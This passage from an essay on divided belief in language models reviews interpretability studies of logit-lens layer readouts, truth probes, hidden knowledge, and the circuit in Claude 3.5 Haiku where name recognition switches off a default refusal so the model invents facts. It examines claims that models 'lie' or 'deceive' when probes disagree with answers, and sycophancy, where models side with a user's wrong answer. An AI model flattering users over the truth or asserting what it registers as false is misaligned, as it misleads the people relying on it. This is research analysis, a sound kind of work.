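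### Why this need not be two beliefs

These results describe three processes. Recall makes "Apple" more likely, copying makes "Google" more likely, and suppression makes copied words less likely. None of them requires the model to represent Google as the company that developed the iPhone. A head that copies the word after "developed by" would presumably also copy the name of an invented company, and suppression acts on true statements as well as false ones.

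The case passes the first of the two tests drawn from Norby's objection, because we can say that a repeated sentence activates copying without mentioning the answer. Copying should therefore weaken when the two sentences are worded differently, and Campregher and colleagues found that it did. With both sentences in the usual form, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 412 of 10,000 prompts. When the first sentence was changed to "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" and the second stayed the same, it gave the true answer in 2,186. But this shows only that copying is a real process with a known trigger.

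To pass the second test, the state that favours "Google" would have to function as a belief. Someone who believed that Google developed the iPhone would also give different answers about who employed its designers and whose logo is on the back, but these studies checked only which of the two names a model produced. Elga and Rayo could still write an access table with "Google" in the row for completing a sentence the model has just seen and "Apple" in the row for completing it without that prompt. On their view, however, a single row is not enough for a belief.

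A defender of divided belief could reply that simple parts can make up a believer. People also acquire beliefs by hearing sentences, even though some cells in the ear only pass on the sound. This is a fair reply, so learning how the heads work can't rule out belief in the model as a whole. But then the evidence has to come from the whole model's behavior, and GPT-2 small gives the rival answer instead of the one that matches the supposed belief about half the time when someone asks an ordinary question.

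### Answers that change between layers

The same conflict can look like a change of mind when we follow it from layer to layer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave eleven models labelled examples followed by a new item to label. In one condition, all the labels were wrong in a consistent way. In a review classification task, for example, every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive".

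To see how the answer developed, they applied the logit lens to each layer:

logits at layer ℓ = W × norm(h*ℓ*)

Here h*ℓ* is the residual stream at the last position after ℓ layers, norm is the model's final rescaling, and W is the matrix of token vectors. The result is the output the model would produce if every later layer added nothing.

In the early layers, it made little difference to accuracy whether the examples had correct or wrong labels. From some middle layer on, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on almost every dataset. The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy over 14 datasets when Halawi and colleagues removed different parts of the network after layer 16.

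| Removed after layer 16 | Accuracy with wrong examples | Accuracy with correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Everything | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Feedforward parts only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

The late attention heads thus cause nearly all of the loss in accuracy. Halawi and colleagues identified five of them, about 1% of the model's heads, that attend to earlier examples of the same kind as the new item and copy their labels. On a toy task, these heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's, whereas five random heads made almost no difference on average. Removing the five heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones, across datasets not used to find the heads.

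A model might also have treated the wrong labels as a new code in which "negative" means positive. To check this, Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in a sentiment dataset. The early layers had scored above chance with the real words, but with the letters they did not. So the model does seem to use the labels' ordinary meanings before the copying heads take effect.

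Halawi and colleagues conjectured that in such contexts a model knows the right answer but imitates the wrong one. The results only partly support this. Removing the late layers brought GPT-J to 47.7%, well short of the 65.5% it reached with correct examples, so for many items the middle layers had no right answer for the late heads to override. Two other models gained little on average, with GPT2-XL rising from 42.0% to 44.6% and GPT-NeoX from 45.2% to 46.1%. Stopping at the layer where the conditions split also helped on most datasets when the examples were correct, so copying falsehoods can't be the only problem in the late layers.

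### How a decoded layer can mislead

The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it were already in the form needed for the final conversion. A middle layer may store information in another form that later layers translate. The lens would then fail to show it, and the answer would seem to appear suddenly a few layers later. Ortu and colleagues warn that the method can fail this way, especially in early layers. Halawi and colleagues describe one remedy, the "tuned lens" of Belrose and colleagues, which trains a translator for each layer on ordinary text and applies it before the conversion.

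In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues saw practically no support for either answer in the first 15 layers, and about half of the final logits appeared only in the last layer. They could not tell whether Llama selects an answer late or selects it earlier in a form the lens can't read.

If the lens shows the right label at layer 16, the model would have printed that label if we had stopped it there. But the model kept running, so it did not give an answer and then take it back. Halawi and colleagues argue that the lens is still better evidence than a probe trained to find the right answer, because it reads a direction that the model itself uses for output. That is a good reason to think the information could have reached the output, but it doesn't make each layer's top-ranked word a belief.

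### Agreeing with a user

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar override in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user endorsed a wrong option by saying something like "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. This rate includes questions a model would have got wrong anyway, and a model that guessed at random would agree with the user a quarter of the time.

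Some of this could be the model copying a letter from the prompt. But attributing the opinion to the user ("I believe") instead of a third person ("they believe") raised the rate by 13.6% on average, and copying can't explain that difference because both versions contain the same letter. Calling the user a beginner or an expert changed a model's rate by at most 4.4%.

To follow the preference through the layers, Wang and colleagues decoded the logits of the four options at each one and turned them into a score between 0 and 1:

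score of an option = (its logit − lowest logit) ÷ (highest logit − lowest logit)

In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct option nor the user's was strongly ahead in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct option pulled ahead if the user had given no opinion, and the user's option pulled ahead if they had given one. The score used here rescales the options' logits to run from 0 to 1. This preserves their order, but a large lead in the score may reflect a tiny difference in logits. For example, logits of 1.02, 1.01, 1.00 and 1.00 give scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, as do logits of 12, 6, 0 and 0.

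In Wang and colleagues' results, the model never strongly preferred the correct option at any layer when the user gave an opinion. They describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but the opinion seems to have prevented the correct answer from forming, so there was no finished answer to override. This matters for a theory of divided belief because, if the network had first settled on the right answer and then suppressed it, we might have found two conflicting states in one run. The evidence shows only that, in separate runs with different prompts, the model chooses the correct option in one and the user's option in the other.

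They also tested the cause with activation patching, which swaps activations between runs. Putting the vector from a run without a user opinion into a run with one reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. However, they made the swap at layer 32, Llama's last. By then the vector holds almost everything that determines the answer, so swapping it is close to swapping the answers themselves. The result confirms that the final vector controls the output, but it doesn't show where the preference came from.

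*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares how models represent agreement with users on factual questions and on matters of opinion. Gemma-3-12B-IT represents the two in a more unified way than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does, so an account of how one model gives in to its users may not fit another.

### Recognising a name and declining to answer

In another case, the competition is over whether to answer at all. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that later ones have replaced. The researchers broke the model's activity into features, which are patterns of activation they could match to concepts, and traced how these features strengthen or weaken one another.

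Researchers found a circuit in Claude that is on by default and makes it reply that it doesn't have enough information. If someone asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for familiar names becomes active and inhibits this circuit, so Claude answers. If someone asks about Michael Batkin, an unknown person, nothing inhibits the circuit and Claude declines. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, or inhibited those for unknown names, Claude consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

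The same thing sometimes happens without any intervention. When Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, recognition can still switch off the default refusal, and Claude then makes something up. Like Lucille, who recognised the name Gretl when she could not recall it, Claude accesses a familiar name separately from the facts that go with it. But Lucille's recognition gave the right answer to the question she was asked, whereas Claude's shows only that the name is familiar.

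The refusal circuit is active before any particular name has come up, so it works more like a default than a judgement about Batkin. When recognition inhibits the circuit, Claude need not have formed another judgement about him, so it would be a stretch to say that Claude believes both that it knows what he does and that it doesn't. As with the brake on copying, one process controls whether another affects the output, and Claude can give a false answer without having stored anything false. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools. The interventions are the strongest evidence for this circuit, because they changed Claude's answers in the predicted direction.

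## When a probe and the model's answer disagree

The logit lens reads a middle layer by applying the model's own output layer to it. A trained probe isn't tied to the output in this way, so it can classify a statement as false while the model goes on to assert it. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave an early demonstration of this in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, whose title is a bold interpretation of the result.

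They compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They ran these through two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, and trained a small neural network to classify the statements as true or false from the models' activations. To test it on one topic, they trained it on the other five. At the best layer, it was right about 71% of the time for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, where guessing would give 50%. When they showed OPT a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether a statement was true, it was right only about 54% of the time.

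That last figure makes "lying" an odd word for what OPT was doing, because a model that is barely above chance when asked has no settled false answer that could contradict a true internal state. Azaria and Mitchell explain how a model could produce a falsehood and then register it as false, with no intent to deceive. The model generates one token at a time and can't take a token back. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is plausible because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. GPT-4 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which it isn't. A false completion can also be the most likely one because many true completions split the probability between them.

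The probe was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written, reaching 64% at the best layer. It classified about 70% of them as true, although only about half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used some of the sentences to choose a higher cut-off for classifying a sentence as true, about 0.88 instead of 0.5, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. Some of the probe's errors therefore came from a badly placed cut-off, which can also cause errors in a model's answers.

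*Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that the classifier also failed on negated statements. Researchers still use the method. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a probe of this kind to score each option in a multiple-choice question, and takes the highest-scoring option as a sign of what the model has stored.

### Confabulation, deception and heterogeneity

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked in *Cognitive Dissonance* whether gaps between probes and answers justify saying that a model is lying. They tested two language models on three datasets. For each item, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to the right answer when asked the question (a query), and the probability assigned to it by a probe trained on labelled examples. In a talk on the paper, Casper (2023) describes the usual pattern as something like 70% accuracy for queries and 75% for probes. This gap does not by itself show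 that the model knows the truth and says something else in the remaining 5% of cases.

Averages can't establish that, because they don't show which items the two methods disagree on or how confident each one is. Liu and colleagues therefore placed every item on a square, with the query's probability along one side and the probe's along the other. Items near the diagonal are cases of agreement. They sorted the rest into three classes:

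- Confabulation: one side is uncertain and the other is not. Usually the interesting case is an unsure model with a confident probe, but it can be the other way round.
- Deception: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- Heterogeneity: queries and probes do well on different items, so neither is simply the better source.

"Deception" here requires only that two confident scores point in opposite directions. Casper puts the word in quotation marks, and meeting this definition doesn't settle whether the model is lying.

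Liu and colleagues chart the shares of the three classes but do not give percentages. Deception was frequent on only one dataset, CREAK, whose claims require common sense about particular people, places and things. On the other datasets, confabulation and heterogeneity accounted for much more of the disagreement. Casper adds that the plots tended to be roughly symmetrical about the diagonal, whereas concealed truths should have produced a cluster on one side. The CREAK cases remain the best candidates for a hidden contrary state, but the probe may have learned patterns in how people write false claims from its training examples.

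### How a better calibrated probe can win

A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims that score 0.7 are true. A probe learns from labelled examples where to draw the line between true and false. A model that answers without examples doesn't get this information, and it may favour one answer whenever it is unsure, as OPT favoured "true". The example below uses invented numbers for 100 claims, half of them true, sorted into four groups by the model's activations.

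| Signs in the activations | Claims | Of which true | Model's probability of "true" | Probe's probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signs of truth | 30 | 30 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Weak signs of truth | 20 | 14 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Weak signs of falsehood | 20 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Strong signs of falsehood | 30 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

If we count every score above 0.5 as "true", the model gets 30 + 14 + 6 + 30 = 80 claims right and the probe gets 30 + 14 + 14 + 30 = 88. The whole difference comes from the third group, where the model's score is only slightly above 0.5. The two never confidently disagree on a claim. They also rank the four groups in the same order, so their AUROC is identical, and raising the model's cut-off to 0.6 would bring it to 88 as well. The probe's higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that it contains information missing from the model's answers.

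Casper thinks that this explains most of the probes' real advantage. He reports that when the team trained the model itself on correct examples from a dataset, querying it worked better than using the probe. The original comparison was between a trained probe and a model without this training, so the probe's lead was poor evidence that the model had knowledge its answers didn't express. The training may still have taught the model to express knowledge it already had, as a defender of hidden knowledge could argue.

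Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. In its simplest form, such a combination is a weighted average:

combined probability = λ × model's probability + (1 − λ) × probe's probability

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher tunes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a true claim gets 0.90 from the model and 0.40 from the probe, while a false claim gets 0.55 from the model and 0.20 from the probe. Each method alone gets one claim wrong. With λ at 0.5, the averages are 0.65 for the true claim and 0.375 for the false one. Averaging classifies both claims correctly because the more confident method happens to be correct on each.

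This result also counts against the idea that the model's answers conceal a truth the probe has found. If they did, combining the answers with the probe should have made the predictions worse. The improvement makes more sense if queries and probes draw on partly different information and make different mistakes, as Casper describes.

### A different kind of dissonance

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, use "cognitive dissonance" differently, to mean a model's encounter with evidence against a view it has just stated. They asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then showed each model a counter-claim that it had written itself. They attributed the counter-claims to sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and backed them with evidence ranging from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. The models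 barely changed their ratings of clearly false claims, but shifted more towards the counter-claim when the original claim was exaggerated or too absolute.

For two of the models, Qi and Lerman also compared the confidence the model stated with the spread of its probability over the seven ratings:

gap = stated confidence − (1 − H)

H is a normalised entropy. It is 0 if one rating has all the probability and 1 if all seven have equal shares. If a model reports a confidence of 0.9 but splits its probability evenly between two ratings, H is about 0.36 and the gap is about 0.26, so the reported confidence is too high. In Qwen3.5-9B, larger gaps correlated with larger changes of stance (0.18). In Llama-3.3-70B, the gap made no significant difference, but changes in H correlated with changes of stance (0.19).

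Correlations of that size account for less than 4% of the variation. The paper calls H internal uncertainty, but H also comes from the model's output probabilities, so Qi and Lerman were not comparing a probe with an answer. They add a case in which a model's report of its own certainty is only weakly related to the probabilities behind its choice, which can happen without two opposed beliefs about health.

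### Correct answers that a model rarely or never gives

Better evidence of hidden knowledge comes from experiments in which a probe picks out the right answer to a question that the model keeps getting wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on ten datasets. They first found that a probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal of whether the answer is correct is strongest at "Hartford". On trivia questions put to Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe at that position separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.71 at the last token. The best score they computed from the model's output probabilities reached 0.75.

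They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy improved on all three tasks they tried. The gain was small on trivia questions that the model mostly got right, but reached 30 to 40 percentage points on some other groups of questions, such as those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer and occasionally the right one.

These large gains call for caution because Orgad and colleagues formed the groups by how often the model was right. When one wrong answer makes up more than half of the 30 answers, choosing the most frequent answer always fails by definition, so almost any other method will look good in comparison. Still, the probe often found the right answer even though it was in the minority.

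A probe could do this partly by detecting doubt. Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to predict what kind of error a model was prone to on a question. The probes were much better at identifying questions that drew many different answers (AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.90) than questions on which the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Inside-Out* that sorting single statements into right and wrong may reflect uncertainty, since someone can tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

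They designed a stricter test. For about 1,700 questions about who married someone, who wrote a book, which label represents a musician or which company makes a product, they drew 1,000 answers from each of three models and added the single answer the model would give if it always took the likeliest token. If the correct answer in their database was missing, they added that too. Another model labelled all the answers right or wrong. For each question, they then calculated

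K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

K is close to an AUROC computed within a single question, so general doubt about the question can't raise it. Under the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states gives a clearly higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities. The internal score came from a linear probe. The external scores included the probability of producing the answer and P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it.

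One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to Gemma 2 9B. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
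| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probe ranks the right answer higher in all eight, although Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

In all three models and for all four kinds of question, the probe had a higher average K than any external score. Its relative lead over the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% in Llama-3-8B to 57% in Gemma. For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the right answer in the database a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

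Choosing the most likely token at each step gave the correct answer 21.2% of the time on average. Letting the probe choose among sampled answers raised this modestly, to 23.7%. The probe would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples.

"Perfect knowledge", their term for a K of 1, is also weaker than it sounds. In the Volvo example, the probe gives its top answer 0.465 and no other answer more than 0.08. If these scores are taken as probabilities, each candidate is more likely wrong than right. The ranking is perfect, but nobody with that level of confidence would claim to know who made the bus. Gekhman and colleagues also acknowledge that they used one wording per question and did not test related facts. For example, a test of whether a model knows that Paris is the capital of France might also check that it places Paris in France. All three models were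 small, with at most nine billion parameters.

The objection from calibration applies only in part here. A cut-off in the wrong place can't explain the gap, because K depends only on how the answers are ranked. But the probe learned from about 2,000 labelled questions, while P(True) had none. Gekhman and colleagues did not train the models to check answers on the same material, and Liu and colleagues' result reversed when they made that comparison. Some of the 40% gap may come from this difference in training.

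### From readable to believed

Suppose a probe reads the right answer from a model's activations, but the model outputs a different one. We would have to rule out two other explanations before concluding that the model believes the right answer. The probe may have computed the answer itself, or the activations may contain the information without the model ever using it.

A probe can calculate whether a statement is true instead of reading that information from the model. Suppose a model reads "7 + 8 = 15" and its activations contain the three numbers but nothing about whether the equation is true. A classifier with several layers could learn to add the first two numbers and compare the result with the third. A linear probe couldn't do this, because the only weighted sum that helps is the first number plus the second minus the third. That sum is zero for true equations but can be positive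 or negative for false ones, so no single cut-off separates true equations from false ones.

Azaria and Mitchell used a classifier with three hidden layers, so it could do some calculation of its own. To check that it wasn't just memorising, they also trained it on randomly shuffled labels. Its accuracy on the training data was 86.4% with the true labels but only 62.5% with the shuffled ones. The same kind of classifier, trained on representations from BERT, an older language model, scored about 54% on new topics, so not every encoding of the sentences is enough.

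Gekhman and colleagues had a stronger defence. Their probe was linear, and they removed overlaps between the facts in its training and test questions. Learning about other buses and other marriages couldn't teach the probe who made the Volvo B58, so most of the information it needed must have come from the model. The wording of the answers may still have helped a little, because the right answers in training were those that matched the database's wording, and the answers that the researchers later added came from the same database. Wording can't fully explain the Volvo example, though, because the probe also ranked plain "Volvo" above every wrong answer.

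These controls show, at best, that the information is in the model, not that the model uses it. Suppose a model's final vector has two numbers and its output depends only on the first. If the second happens to track truth, a probe will read it with perfect accuracy, yet we could set it to zero on every run without changing the output. Liu and colleagues also caution that a probe's success doesn't mean the model relies on what the probe has found.

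To find out, researchers have to change the internal state and see what happens to the answer. The hidden-knowledge results come from probes that scored existing answers without changing the model's internal state, both in Orgad and colleagues' selection test and in *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues cite other researchers' studies in which steering, a deliberate change to a model's activations while it runs, led the model to answer correctly where it had failed before. But a change strong enough to alter an answer may work through a process the model doesn't normally use. Researchers can also remove what the probe reads and check whether the model's ordinary answers get worse.

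Halawi and colleagues came closer to this when they removed GPT-J's late attention heads and recovered some correct labels that those heads had overridden. Orgad and colleagues raise the possibility of a similar effect in their own results, with mechanisms that favour likely words overriding others that favour true ones.

Behaviour provides a different kind of evidence. In every setting that Gekhman and colleagues tried, P(True) ranked the answers better than the probability of producing them. Gemma would almost never name Volvo Buses, but it accepted the name when someone proposed it, much as Lucille accepted Gretl. It accepted BMW Group just as readily, so its recognition was less reliable than Lucille's. Here the model itself uses the information, and an access table can record it, with one row for naming an answer and another for checking one. The two conditions also pass the first test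 drawn from Norby, since we can tell them apart without looking at the model's replies.

The probe's further lead over P(True) doesn't belong in such a table, because reading the model's activations doesn't give the model anything to choose. If someone finds a task in which the model acts on the extra information, the table will need a new row. Until then, the model contains the information but no known task shows the model using it, so there is little reason to call it a second belief.

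## Whether a model has one truth direction or several

Probes can contradict each other, just as they can contradict the model's answers. If a model had a single truth direction, any well-trained probe should find it, and probes trained on different statements should agree. When they disagree, the model may encode truth in more than one way. That would resemble Lewis's two maps of Princeton more closely than a disagreement between a probe and an answer does. But the model may instead have one encoding that some probes detect poorly, or even none, with each probe detecting something that only correlates with truth in its own training data.

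### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find truth in a model's activations without telling the probe which statements were true. They instead used the fact that a clear-cut statement and its negation have opposite truth values, a pattern they expected few other features in a model to follow.

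Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and saves the model's vector for each. The most obvious difference between the two vectors is the answer word itself. To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which we can call *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible on average:

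loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. With this term alone, a probe could give every text 0.5. The second term penalises the smaller score, which pushes the probe to score one of the texts near 0. That term alone would let the probe give both texts 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two scores of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and two scores of 0 give 1 + 0 = 1.

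A probe that gives 1 to every false text and 0 to every true one also has a loss of zero, so the method sorts texts into two groups without establishing which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate. Across ten datasets, the probe's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

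The loss depends only on the scores, so it can't distinguish truth from another feature that takes opposite values in the two texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes only the most salient difference between the texts, and the next most salient one may not be knowledge.

### Trouble with the word "not"

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) went back to labelled data, but with very simple statements, such as which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger. They ran these through three LLaMA-2 models. In the two larger ones, true and false statements of the same kind formed separate groups when plotted along the two directions in which the vectors varied most. Probes trained on one topic also worked on quite different topics. For example, those trained on number comparisons were over 95%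 accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

These probes detected more than plausible text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where, as in this example, the likelier text tends to be false.

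Marks and Tegmark found, however, that the direction separating true from false statements about cities did not always match the direction for their negations. The two were opposite in the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, then at right angles, and roughly aligned only in later layers. They credit Levinstein and Herrmann with noticing that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers also had trouble with negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal*, which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) summarise in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. On this account, truth takes up two dimensions. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not", while the other also separates them but with true and false reversed for negated statements.

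### The same probe at every layer

Bürger and colleagues had studied a single layer. Poulis and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models, which have about two to nine billion parameters each. Most of their reported results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They read the vector at the last token and used statements of increasing difficulty, mostly about the same cities.

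| Kind of statement | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early layers |
| One fact, negated | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers |
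| Counting over five or six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late layers, less clearly |
| Arithmetic with one to three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | Late layers, less clearly with more operations |

Probes trained on affirmative factual statements were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, they also worked on negated statements.

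A small example shows what the probe could be reading in the early layers. Suppose a layer stores two numbers for each statement. The truth number is positive if the statement is true and negative if it is false. The match number is positive if the city and the country belong together and negative if they don't, and takes no account of "not". If we write +1 for true and for affirmative, and −1 for false and for negated, then

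match = truth × affirmative

"Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so its match is (−1) × (−1) = +1, which is correct because Paris and France belong together. Marks and Tegmark suggested a feature of this kind and called it "close association".

Truth and match always have the same sign in affirmative statements, so affirmative training data can't distinguish them. Both probes were trained only on the two affirmative statements. A simple probe subtracts the average vector of the false statements from that of the true ones, so it gives more weight to whichever of truth and match the layer stores more strongly. In the table, the early layer stores match twice as strongly as truth, and the later layer stores truth twice as strongly as match.

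| Statement | True? | Early layer: truth, match | Early probe: truth + 2 × match | Later layer: truth, match | Later probe: 2 × truth + match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | 1, 2 | 5 | 2, 1 | 5 |
| Paris is in Norway | no | −1, −2 | −5 | −2, −1 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Norway | yes | 1, −2 | −3 | 2, −1 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France | no | −1, 2 | 3 | −2, 1 | −3 |

Both probes have an AUROC of 1 on the affirmative pair. On the negated pair, the early probe's AUROC is 0 and the later probe's is 1. More generally, if a layer stores truth with strength *t* and match with strength *m*, a true negated statement gets a score of *t*² − *m*². The probe therefore ranks negated statements in reverse when match is stronger, can't separate true from false when the two are equal, and ranks them correctly when truth is stronger. A probe trained only on negated statements would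 have the same weight for truth and the opposite weight for match. Its direction would point mostly against the original probe's in the early layer, at right angles to it in a layer where the strengths are equal, and mostly the same way in the later layer. Marks and Tegmark observed the same sequence in LLaMA-2.

The measurements in Llama fit this picture quite well. Poulis and colleagues took Bürger and colleagues' two directions and calculated how much of the truth-related variation in the vectors each one explains. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explains about 38% and the general truth direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, the two directions explain about 33% each, and by layer 16 the general direction explains more. The two-dimensional account may therefore describe only one stage of the model's processing.

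On this explanation, nothing in the early layers marks "Paris is not in Norway" as false. The probe correctly detects that Paris and Norway don't go together, but the researcher mislabels its score as a measure of truth. The reversal also doesn't show that an early layer stores truth, since in the example the early probe would behave the same way if the truth number were missing. One way to test whether the layer stores truth is to train a probe on affirmative and negated statements together. A linear probe can't multiply match by affirmative, so it can succeed only if the layer already stores something like their product.

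Another reason not to treat early and late layers as two fragments is that nobody can prompt layer 7 on its own. It therefore has no row in an access table, and its contents affect the table only through what later layers do with them.

### Harder statements

Counting is different because no single change in the middle layers fixes it. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-city counting had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city counting, while one trained on five-city counting reached 0.82. Two-city statements probably don't require counting, since checking whether both cities are in the country is enough. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list one city at a time, nearly all of the drop came between two cities and three.

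Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two and worse still on sums with three. Training on harder sums didn't help much, since a probe trained on two operations still scored below 0.65 on three.

Poulis and colleagues argue that the failure on counting can't simply be a lack of ability, because a probe trained on the same task finds a usable signal. But they didn't check what the models answer to these questions. A model with eight billion parameters may not have a definite count of how many of five cities are in Germany by the end of the sentence, particularly if it can't write out its working. Its activations might then contain partial clues that a probe trained on the task can combine, but no clear true-or-false result for a general truth direction to represent. The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues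 acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length.

### Asking the model to judge

The researchers also compared bare statements with prompts that asked for a judgement. One version was just "The city of Paris is in France." The other put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions found with the two prompts were almost at right angles. But different wordings of the request gave directions very close to each other.

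Asking for a judgement also made some probes more general. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of factual statement without the request, and 1.0 with it. A probe trained on two-operation sums improved from weak results to 0.96. A meaningless opening ("Green table running bright") or an instruction to read the sentence moved the directions less and didn't produce this improvement. In the Gemma models, however, the request mainly helped probes trained on counting to work on simple facts.

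This may mean the model has one encoding of truth for reading and another for judging, but two directions at right angles don't have to disagree. Suppose a vector's first and second numbers are both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A probe that uses only the first number is at right angles to a probe that uses only the second, yet both classify every statement the same way. The directions in Llama differ, but each separates true from false city statements almost perfectly under its own prompt.

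In one control experiment, Poulis and colleagues kept "Is the following correct?" but left out "Answer:", and the truth directions were again very similar to those for bare statements. This suggests that the request has its main effect at the position where the model is about to reply. The vector there may encode the coming "Yes" or "No" as well as, or instead of, an assessment of the statement. That would explain why different wordings of the request give such similar directions, and why a probe trained on statements about sums works on statements about cities, since "Yes" is the right reply to a true statement on any subject.

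### Changing the labels

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested how firmly a truth boundary is fixed. Besides true and false statements about cities, medicines and words, they used statements that are neither. Some were fictional, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others were synthetic, with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They first trained a probe with only the true statements labeled True and everything else labeled Not True. They then relabeled one group of the neither-true-nor-false statements as True and trained the probe again. They counted a retraction each time the new probe rejected a true statement that the original probe had accepted.

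The table gives retractions as a percentage of all the true test statements, pooled over 21 models.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with spelling like that of real names | 0.7% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
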